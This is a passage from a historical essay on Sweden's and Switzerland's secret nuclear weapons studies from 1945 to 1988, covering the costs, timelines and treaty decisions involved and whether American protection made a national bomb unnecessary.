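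Prime Minister Tage Erlander, whose party was split on the question, recommended doing research on protection against nuclear weapons and deciding later whether to build one. Parliament agreed that month. The programme it approved cost five-sixths as much as the one it turned down. The two programmes shared much of the same knowledge, because building shelters or planning a defence against a nuclear weapon requires knowing how the weapon works. The protection programme even included work with plutonium, as long as it was not weapons-grade.

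The government's bill ruled out research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons. But parliament wanted to be free to choose a bomb later without losing much time, and FOA could hardly keep that choice open without preparing for it. In December 1959 a Social Democratic party committee tried to resolve this conflict. It recommended broader protection research, since nobody could draw a clear line between protection and design, but opposed research with the direct aim of manufacturing a weapon. It thought parliament did not need to decide about design research before 1963 at the earliest. The government's instructions to FOA for 1960 and 1961 were stricter on paper, prohibiting research meant to provide the technical and economic groundwork for making or testing nuclear weapons.

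In 1960 AB Atomenergi delivered a set of studies that FOA had ordered on producing weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing. When the head of the army asked how small a nuclear shell could be, FOA answered that a 15-centimetre gun could fire one weighing 40 kilograms. According to Arms Control Wonk, about a hundred scientists and engineers were working on weapon design at Grindsjön, south of Stockholm, by the end of the 1950s. They squeezed small samples of plutonium with explosives to see how the metal behaved, and built a prototype of the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. Some of them later said no one had ever instructed them to build a weapon.

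A public dispute over whether FOA had broken the rules began in 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson wrote in the magazine Ny Teknik that a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers had deceived parliament. The government appointed Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer at the defence ministry, to investigate. In 1987 Forssberg concluded that FOA had always followed its instructions and that the government had kept parliament informed.

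Jonter's view lies between these. He found that FOA exceeded its limits a few times between 1958 and 1962, most clearly in the plutonium studies. But he rejects the charge of deception, because ministers must have known and parliament's defence committee was entitled to see the secret files, though most members never looked. From 1962, FOA's instructions no longer included the prohibition. Jonter suspects the government preferred this to asking parliament for permission and being refused.

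Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (Part 1)* (2009) goes further, calling the protection work "a systematic offensive programme". It reports that Erlander told the Supreme Commander that protection research included work on the weapon itself. The essay relies heavily on a radio documentary, whereas Jonter's account rests on firmer evidence. His sources still have gaps, since several of the plutonium studies were secret when he wrote. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate also paid for his reports, to show the International Atomic Energy Agency that all weapons work had stopped, but that purpose did not require him to find that a state institute had exceeded its instructions. In a later article, Jonter described protection research as, in effect, a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if its policy changed.

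### A hundred tactical weapons

The most detailed plan came in February 1962 from a group preparing the Supreme Commander's next defence proposal. The group wanted 100 tactical weapons for use against invading forces rather than Soviet cities. They would have explosive yields of roughly 5 to 50 kilotons, and the Lansen attack aircraft would carry most of them. Missiles and submarine torpedoes were other possibilities. The group dismissed buying weapons abroad because this would compromise Sweden's position outside the military alliances.

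The cost depended mainly on the reactor and on how the weapons would reach their targets. The cheapest version, with a separate plutonium reactor and only aircraft for delivery, came to 1,115 million kronor. The most expensive, which used the Marviken reactor and added missiles and submarines, came to 1,988 million. The group calculated that the programme would take 5 per cent of the defence budget if it ran from 1965 to 1975, or 2.7 per cent if it ran until 1980. On these figures Sweden could afford the bomb, though planners who want a weapon tend to underestimate its cost.

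The group proposed that Sweden prepare step by step, so that it could add the weapons fairly quickly later. It did not ask for an immediate decision to build them. If an international ban came about, the group wanted Sweden to stop and destroy the plants.

| Study | What it planned | Estimated cost (million kronor) | First weapon expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5 to 10 weapons a year | 450, excluding the build-up years | 1956 or later |
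| 1955 | 3 or 5 weapons a year | 250 or 350, plus 30 or 45 a year | 1963 to 1965, or about 1961 with extra effort |
| 1958 | Research and a prototype | 120 | 1966 |
| 1962 | 100 weapons with aircraft, missiles or submarines | 1,115 to 1,988 | 1972, or 1968 to 1969 with quick heavy-water orders |
| 1965 | 100 weapons with their carriers | 1,950 | About 1971 |

The costs in the table are hard to compare because they cover different things, but the dates are easier to compare. In 1948 FOA thought that a bomb was at least eight years away, and in 1965 the military still put it five and a half years away. Swedish scientists had learned a great deal in between, but each estimate was measured from a decision to build that was never made, and work had not started on the plants that took longest to build. The 1962 group blamed the latest delay on the slow civilian programme.

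### From a refused grant to a signed treaty

The joint programme ended in 1965, when it was settled that Marviken would run on imported enriched uranium, by then much cheaper than Swedish fuel. The imported fuel came with inspections, so Sweden could not use the reactor for weapons and would have needed a separate one to build a bomb.

The Supreme Commander did not ask for nuclear weapons in his 1965 defence plan, partly because the armed services no longer agreed about them. But senior officers still wanted to shorten the time Sweden would need to build a bomb once it decided to, by designing the plants in advance and storing heavy water. They estimated that this would cost 50 million kronor. FOA requested 6 million for research towards this goal. The government granted 3 million in the 1966 budget, and only for other purposes, such as long-term defence planning. Jonter regards this refusal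 as the practical end of Sweden's plans for a bomb.

Some officers may have kept pursuing a bomb a little longer. Arms Control Wonk reports that as Marviken ran into trouble in 1966 and 1967, the military sketched an emergency plan to drain the American heavy water from Ågesta and replace it with heavy water from Norway, but the plan was never carried out.

Sweden formally renounced nuclear weapons in 1968. Parliament approved a defence bill stating that they were not in the country's interest, and on 19 August the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it ratified in January 1970. FOA continued its plutonium experiments until 1972, by then only for protection research, then cleaned out the laboratory and handed its plutonium to AB Atomenergi. Many of its weapons researchers went to work on disarmament.

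No Swedish government ever decided to build a nuclear weapon. Meyer's definition of a nuclear weapons programme requires such a decision, so Jonter concludes that Sweden made very thorough preparations for a programme but never had one.

### How close Sweden came

Larsson also claimed in Ny Teknik that in 1965 Sweden could have built its first weapon within six months if parliament had approved it. He was right that the scientists knew enough to build one. The Supreme Commander's working party thought in 1961 that Sweden could already make a rough first device if it had the plutonium, and Jonter agrees that this was possible in 1965.

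But Sweden did not have enough plutonium. One weapon needed about 6 kilograms, and FOA used about 0.7 kilograms in its entire history, nearly all of it borrowed from abroad. The official registers list imports of only about 1.5 kilograms before 1969, a third of which went back to the United States within the year. The used fuel from Ågesta contained plutonium, but Sweden had no plant to extract it in quantity. AB Atomenergi's head of chemistry estimated in 1960 that such a plant would take nine months to plan and two and a half years to build, which alone rules out Larsson's six months.

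Sweden still lacked most of the production chain when it signed the treaty in 1968:

- It had no stock of weapons-grade plutonium and no reprocessing plant.
- It had no suitable reactor that it was free to use. Ågesta contained American heavy water, and Marviken was waiting for enriched fuel from Britain.
- It had too little heavy water without conditions. About 190 of the 202 tonnes in the country came from the United States, and Ågesta's reactor alone held 51.
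- The weapon design was unfinished, and there was no laboratory equipped to shape the plutonium core and assemble the device.
- The Lansen and Draken aircraft needed further technical work before they could carry the bomb.

Jonter gives slightly different estimates of how long all this would have taken. In his 2001 report he placed Sweden in Meyer's most advanced group, whose members need at most two years, and thought Sweden would probably have met that limit. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, writes instead that by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons "within a few years". The later estimate seems better, because Meyer's most advanced group consists of states with an enrichment plant, or with a plutonium-producing reactor and some means of reprocessing its fuel. Sweden had a shielded laboratory where technicians examined used fuel, but this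 was far short of a plant that could supply a hundred weapons.

If Sweden had decided in 1965 to build a bomb, it would probably have had one between about 1968 and 1971, since reprocessing needed more than three years and the military's estimate was five and a half years. Arms Control Wonk suggests that Sweden could have had one in the early 1970s if it had stayed out of the treaty.

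## How Switzerland planned for nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1988

The Swiss army raised the subject of an atomic bomb two days before the Swedish armed forces did. On 15 August 1945 Hans Frick, a senior officer, wrote to Karl Kobelt, the minister in charge of the army, and asked for a prompt study of whether atomic weapons could help defend the country. Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* bases its account on Swiss diplomatic documents, including this letter. On 5 November Kobelt held a conference in Bern that founded a Study Commission for Atomic Energy. Its president was Paul Scherrer, a physics professor at ETH Zurich, the federal technical university.

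### A commission with two tasks

The commission's official task was to coordinate and expand research into the use of atomic energy. In secret guidelines dated 5 February 1946, Kobelt also instructed it to study atomic energy as a means of war and to look for raw materials in Switzerland (quoted in Wildi 2003, *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor*, a history of Swiss reactor development). He went further in another passage, telling the commission to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb" (quoted in English in the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*).

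None of the members objected to the guidelines when they discussed them in March. Wildi suggests that the scientists may have seen a huge gap between preliminary studies and an actual weapon. Scherrer told the meeting that a bomb made from Swiss raw materials was still a long way off.

Kobelt tried to keep the subject inside his own ministry. He refused the economics minister a seat on the commission, arguing that it would not yet discuss applications. He gave way only when the minister insisted, and industry had no seat.

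Parliament heard only about the civilian task. Scherrer drafted the bill to fund the research and left the weapons studies out of it, and Kobelt stated that Switzerland was not planning nuclear armament. The military historian Jürg Stüssi-Lauterburg wrote the government's own account, *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), from the army's internal files. He calls Kobelt's statement "a rather liberal interpretation" of the secret instructions, and adds that admitting the plan would have ended it because foreign governments would have applied irresistible pressure.

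Rumours of secret weapons work still nearly defeated the bill. The upper house rejected it by 17 votes to 14 in October 1946, then passed an almost identical text in December, for reasons Wildi could not find. The bill provided 18 million francs for 1947 to 1951, including 10 million for a reactor if one could be built. This was a very large sum for Swiss science, since ETH spent less than 4 million a year on all its ordinary teaching and research. But it was only about 4 million dollars, while the Manhattan Project had cost around 2 billion.

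### Ten tonnes of uranium

The commission could not spend all the money because it had no uranium. Geologists searched the Alps and found ore with less than 100 grams of uranium per tonne, under half as much as the Swedish shale. The government approached China in 1947, and Scherrer later sounded out South Africa. One member of the commission had also written to Leopold III, the Belgian king then living in Geneva, because Belgium controlled the uranium mines in the Congo. According to Wildi, the commission was prepared to obtain uranium illegally if necessary. It had spent only about 10 million of its 18 million francs when the government dissolved it in 1958.

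Switzerland finally bought ten tonnes of uranium from Belgium in September 1954, with the approval of Britain and the United States. The government stored the metal in a tunnel at the federal gunpowder factory in Wimmis, in the Bernese Alps. About half later went to a research reactor, and the rest, which Stussi-Lauterburg puts at five and a half tonnes, remained as a reserve for the army.

This reserve was too small for an arsenal. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, so five and a half tonnes held about 39 kilograms of it. An enrichment plant would have recovered only part of that. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. The army therefore had enough raw material for about one weapon, but it had no plant to enrich it.

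The reactor work was more substantial, though most of it was civilian. Joye-Cagnard and Strasser (2009) explain in *Energie atomique, guerre froide et neutralité* that the government preferred natural uranium because it wanted independence and plutonium, while the companies preferred enriched uranium from the United States.

Switzerland acquired a light-water reactor and a heavy-water reactor at Würenlingen, north-west of Zurich, where a group of companies had founded Reaktor AG in 1955. The first, later named Saphir, was a small American reactor that the government bought that year after promising to use it only for peaceful purposes. The second, Diorit, was a Swiss design that started up in 1960. Developing it cost more than Reaktor AG could afford, and according to Nuklearforum, the Swiss nuclear industry association, the federal government took over the staff and the site on 1 May 1960.

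Paul Chaudet, who had succeeded Kobelt as defence minister, told his colleagues in 1956 that the army had every interest in a Swiss atomic industry developing as fast as possible. He said the great powers had done the military work first, but in Switzerland that work depended closely on civilian progress. Diorit was also useful to the army because the people who ran it would gain skills that a weapons programme needed. The whole national effort was modest, however. Joye-Cagnard and Strasser put spending on atomic research and reactors from 1945 to 1959 at 45 million francs from the federal government and 18 million from companies.

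### The declaration of July 1958

Interest in a bomb had faded by the mid-1950s but then revived. In December 1955 the finance minister, Hans Streuli, told colleagues that Swiss defence would be much stronger with tactical nuclear weapons, and he later advised Chaudet to sound out the Swedes. Officers' associations wanted the weapons too, and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 strengthened their case.

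In March 1957 the Chief of the General Staff, Louis de Montmollin, convened a secret commission on acquiring nuclear weapons. Its members included the director of Reaktor AG and Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer. The members all agreed that the army needed nuclear weapons, because without them Switzerland would be a military vacuum in the middle of Europe that might attract a Soviet attack. Bindschedler added that a neutral state had a duty to acquire such weapons if nothing else could protect its territory.

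Some commanders had thought about how they would use nuclear weapons. In November 1957 the head of the air force, Etienne Primault, imagined an aircraft like the French Mirage carrying atomic bombs to Moscow. De Montmollin thought the army might have to use them on Swiss soil, even if this greatly harmed civilians.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, received the commission's report on 31 May 1958. The ministers took a public position before discussing it. An anti-nuclear movement had formed that spring, and on 27 June the justice minister, Markus Feldmann, insisted that the government state its view and force its opponents to say whether they supported national defence at all. On 11 July the Federal Council declared that the army must have the most effective weapons to preserve the country's independence and protect its neutrality, and added: "This includes nuclear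 weapons." It had instructed the defence ministry to continue its studies and report in due course.

According to Swissvotes, a University of Bern database on Swiss referendums, many people read this as a decision to acquire the bomb. The Soviet government also read it that way, or chose to. Three days later Anastas Mikoyan, one of the most senior Soviet ministers, told the Swiss ambassador in Moscow that it was the end of Swiss neutrality. After the Soviet news agency repeated the complaint in August, the Swiss government replied through the press that it intended to equip the army with nuclear weapons but had made no final decision to acquire them.

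Cerutti thinks the ministers failed to see how their text would sound abroad. They were more cautious in private. In October Bindschedler told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. This makes the declaration look more like a hedge than a decision to arm.

Under a secret order of 23 December 1958 implementing the declaration, the defence ministry was to study the effects of nuclear weapons and the possibilities of buying or making them, and to intensify the search for Swiss uranium. Any enquiries abroad had to respect neutrality and involve the foreign ministry.

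That condition soon mattered. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. In March, the new Chief of the General Staff, Jakob Annasohn, prompted Chaudet to propose that Switzerland ask the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union whether they would sell it nuclear weapons on commercial terms. Switzerland would ask France the same question and offer to help pay for French tests if Swiss observers could take part. It would also offer Sweden money for joint research.

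The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, was appalled. He wrote that Switzerland would look ridiculous and that all three nuclear powers would probably refuse. Worse, he thought, the Soviet Union alone might agree, in order to embarrass the Swiss. On 5 April the Federal Council turned Chaudet down and ruled that any future approach abroad would need a new decision by the full cabinet. Petitpierre saw no harm in staying in touch with Sweden. The army could keep studying how to make a bomb, but the cabinet had blocked the quicker option of getting one from abroad.

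### What the 1963 report found

Until 1963, Swiss planners had treated the bomb mainly as a military and legal question. Voters had rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, and in May 1963 they rejected a proposal to require a referendum on acquiring them. In April 1963, between the two votes, the General Staff asked three physicists whether Switzerland could make a bomb. Paul Schmid, Walter Winkler and Urs Hochstrasser, the government's delegate for atomic energy, did the work voluntarily alongside their normal jobs. They completed their 58-page report, *Possibilities of Domestic Nuclear Weapons Production*, on 15 November.

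The physicists estimated that a programme to build bombs from enriched uranium would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, and one using plutonium 2,100 million over 27 years. They expected spending to stay below 200 million a year even while the plants were being built, provided there was no great hurry and excluding the aircraft or missiles to carry the weapons. They concluded that Switzerland could probably afford nuclear weapons. For comparison, the government had asked parliament in 1961 for 871 million francs to buy 100 Mirage fighters.

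They were less confident about staffing and test sites, because Switzerland did not have enough qualified specialists and had no obvious place to test a bomb, whereas Sweden had its empty north and access to the sea. The following April, Eugen Studer, the head of planning on the General Staff, suggested exploding test devices in caverns, at a site where the army could seal off everything within two to three kilometres.

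The low uranium estimate is also somewhat doubtful. In 1948, Swedish researchers had dismissed enrichment as far too complex and expensive. The Swiss figure seems to have depended on gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning them at high speed, and five months after the report the General Staff was still asking for money to learn more about centrifuges.

The planners based their work on a first stage of 50 aircraft bombs, each with a yield of 60 to 100 kilotons, about four to seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Mirage could carry such bombs. Annasohn told ministers on 28 November that 50 was only a working assumption and that he personally thought it too few to justify the investment.

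Annasohn also told them that a firmer answer would take three more years and about 20 million francs. Willy Spühler, the energy minister, called a Swiss strategic deterrent nonsense and feared that it would attract a nuclear attack. He said that if he had to answer at once whether Switzerland should make its own weapons, he would say no. The meeting ended without a decision.

### From one specialist to a signed treaty

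The Federal Council agreed to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty while the physicists were still writing. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Chaudet fought hard against joining, and the cabinet needed two meetings to overrule him. But the treaty allowed underground tests and did not restrict building weapons, so tests in Studer's caverns would have been legal. The government announced that it remained free to decide on nuclear arms. Tudda reports in *Reconciling Neutrality and Reality* that Soviet officials complained in December 1964 about this continued refusal to renounce the bomb, which they took as a sign that Switzerland might turn civilian technology into weapons.

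In April 1964, Annasohn formally requested the 20 million francs to look for uranium and to study centrifuges, weapon design and testing. The timing was bad, because on the same day the government had to ask parliament for a huge supplement to the Mirage budget. On 5 June the Federal Council asked for documents on which it could base a decision in about three years, but paid for only one specialist to prepare them. Schmid had wanted to conduct the studies openly and, according to Annasohn, said that constantly lying about his work was against his character. The Federal Council did not take up the idea.

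Switzerland formally kept the option of acquiring nuclear weapons open. In October 1965 the ministers agreed that civilian nuclear energy had priority, but in January 1966 they approved further studies, including of centrifuges and the physics of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. In the defence concept they published that June, they stated that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide whether to acquire them.

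Nello Celio, who replaced Chaudet in 1967, was surprised to discover the 1966 approval. In May he wrote to his colleagues that a defence ministry study of centrifuges and breeders would clearly look as though somebody wanted to develop atomic bombs, and that he wanted the ministry to have nothing to do with it. His planners had proposed a working group growing from 15 to 52 full-time staff over five years, but Celio allowed them two or three people. He still thought it wrong to give up the option of nuclear weapons by treaty without getting something in return.

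The plans kept growing. In 1968 the General Staff calculated that Switzerland could have 400 warheads within 15 years for 100 to 175 million francs a year, or 1.5 to 2.6 billion in total. That was eight times as many bombs as in the first stage of the 1964 plan. A staff of two or three produced the calculation. Celio rejected the secret committee that would have coordinated the work. He then became finance minister, and in 1969 the finance administration refused to budget 1.5 million francs for centrifuges.

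Spühler, by then foreign minister, proposed on 20 August 1968 that Switzerland sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that night, and the government postponed signing until 27 November 1969. Spühler told parliamentary committees that Switzerland would renounce nuclear weapons for at least 25 years, the treaty's initial term. Opponents, especially in the upper house, then delayed ratification until 9 March 1977.

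### What the last committee did

On 30 April 1969, seven months before Switzerland signed the treaty, the defence ministry set up a Working Committee for Nuclear Issues, known by its German initials as the AAA. Its task was to keep Switzerland a "threshold country", one with enough knowledge to start building weapons if the treaty collapsed. Stussi-Lauterburg gives West Germany acquiring the bomb as an example of such a collapse.

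The committee met 27 times in almost twenty years. Its budget for 1970 to 1972 totalled 67,949 francs, including the salaries of two physicists who sat on its scientific advisory council for a time. When Diorit shut down, the Chief of the General Staff, Johann Jakob Vischer, thought the loss was militarily harmless because he wanted to concentrate on enrichment. But he saw no clear sign that ministers wanted Switzerland to be a threshold power. The committee disbanded the advisory council in 1976, when parliament was about to approve the treaty.

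The committee continued its work under a slightly changed mandate after Switzerland ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Staff argued in a policy paper that Switzerland should take every measure the treaty allowed to preserve its threshold status. In 1979 the army chief ordered the committee to write a technical study of how Switzerland could become a threshold power and update it periodically. The committee was also to propose in good time what to do if the world changed completely.

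In practice, the members spent much of the 1980s on other work. Officials brought them projects that were easier to fund with the committee's backing, such as protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which can destroy electronics. The army's procurement chief, who knew best how hard a bomb would be to make, steered discussion away from trigger mechanisms and other weapon technology. The committee did consider how someone might build a makeshift bomb. In 1985 the German military attaché, who knew the titles and authors of the committee's studies, asked for copies, and its technical secretary requested permission to exchange some for German work. The files do not show whether the exchange took place.

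The committee had also lost track of Switzerland's uranium reserve. Its members discussed several times how the country might buy and store uranium, but none mentioned the five and a half tonnes already at Wimmis, though a magazine had printed the location in 1958. In August 1981 the Federal Council placed the reserve under international inspection.

On 31 December 1985 the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loes, asked the defence minister to have the cabinet confirm that Switzerland still wanted to be a threshold country. The minister's reaction was so reserved that de Loes began to talk about closing the committee. In 1987 a member of parliament asked why it still existed. The committee then voted, with one abstention, to ask to be dissolved, and the minister Arnold Koller approved the request on 1 November 1988.

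### When the programme ended

When the Swiss programme ended depends on what one counts as the programme. The Independent, reporting on declassified papers, counted 18 years of active study after the war, which would put the end around 1963. Cerutti regards Switzerland's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 as the definitive break, though not all the later files were open when he wrote. The Swiss National Museum writes that the secret programme continued until 1988, and Stussi-Lauterburg's official chronicle also runs to that year.

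Any serious effort to acquire a bomb is best dated as ending when Switzerland signed the treaty. Until then the General Staff was still planning an arsenal, and ministers had repeatedly refused to rule one out. Afterwards, until 1988, the committee's job was to preserve knowledge of how Switzerland might start again, a weak form of hedging that the treaty permitted. It had neither the money nor the staff to bring a bomb any closer. Stussi-Lauterburg takes the small number of meetings as proof that the committee only kept an option open, and says that by 1981 the cabinet regarded a Swiss bomb as a thing of the past.

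Switzerland never got far beyond studies. It had bought uranium, prospected for more and run two research reactors, but it had no plant to enrich uranium or produce plutonium in quantity, and no weapon design ready to build. The Swiss National Museum says the work reached the stage of a "theoretical possibility". Sweden, by contrast, had experimented with plutonium and explosives, built a prototype neutron source and drawn up detailed plans for the plants it would need.

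The museum says Switzerland did not build a bomb because it lacked uranium, scientists, technology and money. This is convincing for the years until 1954, when Switzerland had no uranium and so could hardly have chosen to forgo a bomb. By 1963, however, the government's own physicists thought Switzerland could probably afford one, and the cabinet declined to spend 20 million francs to find out whether they were right. Switzerland could probably have built a bomb eventually, but Jonter's description of it as a country at a fairly advanced stage of latency seems to overstate how close it was.

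## The view that American protection made a national bomb unnecessary

Canada, Sweden and Switzerland differed greatly in how close they came to building a bomb, but a Soviet attack on any of them would probably have drawn in the United States, so they may have had little use for their own. The political scientist T.V. Paul gave the fullest version of this view in *Power versus Prudence* (2000), where he tested it on pairs of similar countries, including Canada with Australia and Sweden with Switzerland.

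### What a bomb adds and what it puts at risk

Paul calls his theory prudential realism. Like other realists, he holds that states must look after their own security because nobody else reliably will. But he rejects the conclusion many realists draw from this, that any state able to build a bomb will want one.

He argues that the value of a bomb depends on the level of conflict in a country's region. A country in a long rivalry with repeated crises has a clear use for a weapon that could deter its rival, but a country in a region of low or moderate conflict might pay for a bomb for decades without it ever helping.

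A bomb also provokes reactions from other countries, friendly and hostile. A neighbour may start its own programme, an enemy may aim missiles at a country it had previously ignored, and a protector may decide that the new nuclear state can look after itself. These reactions could leave the new nuclear state less safe. A prudent government with little to gain from a bomb and something to lose will therefore abstain, as long as its neighbours do the same.

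American protection reduces what a national bomb would add, and building a bomb might put that protection at risk. Paul limits the theory to states that are not great powers. Otherwise Britain, which built a bomb despite having American protection, would be a counterexample. But whether a middle-sized country behaves like a great power depends partly on its ambitions, which the theory does not explain.

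Officials in all three countries worried about how other countries would react to a bomb. Marcel Cadieux in Ottawa and Willy Spühler in Bern feared that it would make their country a target. Sweden's foreign minister, Östen Undén, argued that a Swedish bomb could provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear strike, according to a chapter by Jonter in Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*. By 1961 Prime Minister Erlander had told Undén that he too thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Soviet anger at Switzerland's 1958 declaration suggests these fears had some basis.

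The two neutrals also made their restraint conditional on that of others, as the theory would predict. Switzerland did so in its 1966 defence concept. The Swedish government noted in its 1968 defence bill that it might have to reconsider if nuclear weapons became a normal part of small nations' forces.

### Canada's unavoidable protection

Canada is the easiest case for the theory, because it had no lasting rival and its powerful neighbour was friendly. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States "will not stand idly by" if another empire threatened to dominate Canadian soil. The promise came seven years before the first atomic bomb, so it was not a nuclear guarantee, but Khazaeli writes that Canadian trust in it grew in the nuclear age.

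Canada's location made the American promise of protection believable. A country that extends a nuclear umbrella risks its own cities to defend another country's, which is why France doubted the American umbrella and built its own bomb. The think tank Defense Priorities (2025), which wants the United States to give up many such commitments, argues that they become less credible when the protected country's fate is not vital to the protector. Canada's fate was plainly vital to the United States, because with so little warning of an attack, the Americans would have had to treat bombers approaching Toronto as a possible attack on New York.

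Canada could hardly have declined this protection, and Ottawa even worried that the United States might act on Canadian territory without permission if Canada failed to secure its own north-west. Khazaeli stresses the lack of a Canadian debate about a bomb. This is consistent with the theory, because governments do not usually debate needs they do not think they have, but modest ambitions could explain it equally well.

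The dates also complicate the argument that American protection made a Canadian bomb unnecessary. When C.D. Howe told Parliament in 1945 that Canada had no intention of making a bomb, no hostile country had one. The Soviet Union did not test its first until 1949. Until then, the lack of a nuclear enemy explains Canada's decision at least as much as American protection does. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, Canadian officers did want nuclear weapons, and they got American ones.

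### What Washington intended for Sweden

Sweden had no alliance and no public assurance of American protection, but American officials privately planned to help it. In April 1960 President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy Toward Scandinavia (Denmark, Norway and Sweden)*. The statement described Sweden's forces as by far the most effective in Scandinavia and said the West could do without Swedish membership of NATO.

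They found it harder to agree on what the United States should do if the Soviet Union attacked. In an early draft, the United States was to be prepared to come to Sweden's defence. The Council deleted this on 1 April and asked the State Department to study the question. Eisenhower approved a more careful version on 10 November. If the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States would "be prepared to come to the assistance of Sweden" as part of a response by NATO or the United Nations.

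This was much less than a nuclear umbrella. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower approved it only as a basis for the United States' own planning. NATO was therefore not to plan for the response, even though it might have to carry it out. President Kennedy rescinded the whole policy on 2 May 1962, less than eighteen months later, and a Swedish inquiry found no sign of a new one for Scandinavia in the 1960s.

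That inquiry was the Commission on Neutrality Policy. Its 1994 report, *Had there been a war*, examined Sweden's secret preparations for receiving Western military help, using archives in several countries and information from more than 200 people. The report shows that American officials had reasons both to tell Sweden their intentions and to keep quiet. The officials preparing the 1960 policy cited a general rule that the United States should, in appropriate cases, announce its intentions in time to deter a limited attack. But in 1952 their predecessors had not wanted Sweden to think it could have all the benefits of NATO membership without the obligations.

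Swedish commanders came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, although Washington apparently never told the Swedish government this. Jonter attributes their belief to a change they noticed in American attitudes. Washington had in fact begun to let Sweden buy and manufacture American missiles, which also gave it leverage over Sweden. In Jonter's view, the belief made it easier for officers and the Conservative Party, the bomb's main supporter in parliament, to give up the bomb.

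### What Swedish planners expected

Swedish leaders expected some Western help long before they lost interest in a bomb. In his 1954 plan, Supreme Commander Nils Swedlund called for Swedish nuclear weapons and also wrote that Sweden could not resist a great power for long without outside support. In the secret version, he added that direct Western help would come only quite some time after war broke out, although Sweden might benefit from Western strategic bombing before then. He evidently did not think the prospect of American bombers made a Swedish bomb unnecessary.

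Defence ministry officials went into more detail in a February 1956 memorandum for a committee that included the defence minister and two opposition leaders. Their first example of direct Western help was an atomic strike on an invasion fleet as it assembled. Swedish officers wanted their own tactical weapons for much the same purpose, so Western weapons could in principle have replaced them. But the officials thought such help unlikely in the opening phase of a major war, and warned that Sweden could never be certain of getting it.

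In his 1957 plan, the Supreme Commander singled out a war without nuclear strikes as especially dangerous, because the Soviet Union would then have more forces to spare for Sweden. By that reasoning, Sweden should have wanted a bomb more in the early 1960s, when the Kennedy administration moved away from the idea of using nuclear weapons massively at the start of a war. According to Jonter, the American shift instead led Swedish planners to reconsider how much nuclear weapons mattered, and support for a Swedish bomb weakened. This fits the umbrella explanation poorly, because a protector that has become more reluctant to use its nuclear weapons should be less reassuring.

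The clearest Swedish statement about a nuclear umbrella came in 1968 from the parliamentary defence committee that recommended against a Swedish bomb. The committee wrote that anyone planning to attack Sweden had to consider the possibility of a nuclear response, even though Sweden had no nuclear weapons. For practical purposes, Sweden was therefore under that umbrella in much the same way as its neighbours, two of which belonged to NATO. The committee's chairman, Karl Frithiofson, added in a newspaper article that Swedish non-alignment meant little, if anything, in this context.

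The committee's reasoning did not depend on a promise or on American goodwill. The committee assumed that the Soviet Union would attack Sweden only as part of a larger war, in which the Western powers would have their own reasons to strike the attacking forces. The possibility of such strikes might deter an attacker even if the United States had said nothing about defending Sweden. This partly answers the objection that protection nobody had promised is a weak reason to give up a weapon.

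The evidence that this belief changed Swedish policy is still thin. In the 1965 plan that dropped the request for nuclear weapons, the Supreme Commander wrote that Sweden could not count on outside help as alliance members could. He may have been reluctant to admit relying on the West, as officials of a neutral country usually were. But by the time the committee wrote so openly about an umbrella, the government had already refused the money needed to continue the plans for a bomb. The belief probably helped the bomb's supporters accept a decision that was going against them anyway, which is close to what Jonter claims.

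### Switzerland and the measurement of threats

Switzerland had no promise of protection either, but it was surrounded by NATO members and neutral Austria, and a Soviet army could hardly have reached it without a wider European war. *The Armed Neutrality Paradox* (Nilsson and Wyss, 2016), a study of American policy towards Sweden and Switzerland in the late 1940s and early 1950s, found that diplomatic, economic and technological ties drew both countries into the Western security system, until parts of their armed forces were hard to separate from NATO's.

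Swiss officers did not feel safe enough to do without a bomb despite these ties. Their interest in one peaked a few years later, in 1957 and 1958. Under Paul's theory, we would expect less interest from a country so well protected.

The Swiss case also raises the problem of how to measure a threat. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 strengthened the case for a Swiss bomb, but the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, closer to Switzerland, only delayed Switzerland's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Between the two invasions, Switzerland had gained new ministers, held two referendums on nuclear weapons and begun to think differently about what neutrality required. These changes seem to have affected how dangerous the Soviet Union looked to the Swiss, or at least whether they saw a bomb as the answer. If so, the level of threat cannot be treated as an independent cause of the decision.

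The best reply is that the danger really had changed. The superpowers had become more careful with each other after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so an invasion inside the Soviet bloc was less likely to lead to a general war. This is probably part of the answer, but Swiss officials who lived through the same events disagreed about what they meant. In 1968 Spühler wanted to sign the treaty while the General Staff was still planning an arsenal.

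### Why interest arose and why it faded

The differences between countries are some of the best support for the theory. Canada had the firmest protection and never planned a bomb. Denmark and Norway had NATO's formal promise of defence and refused even to have American warheads on their soil in peacetime. Sweden and Switzerland had no such promise, and both made plans for a bomb. Swedish supporters initially wanted one to deter the Soviet Union and uphold non-alignment, which makes sense for a country that could not be sure anyone would come to its aid.

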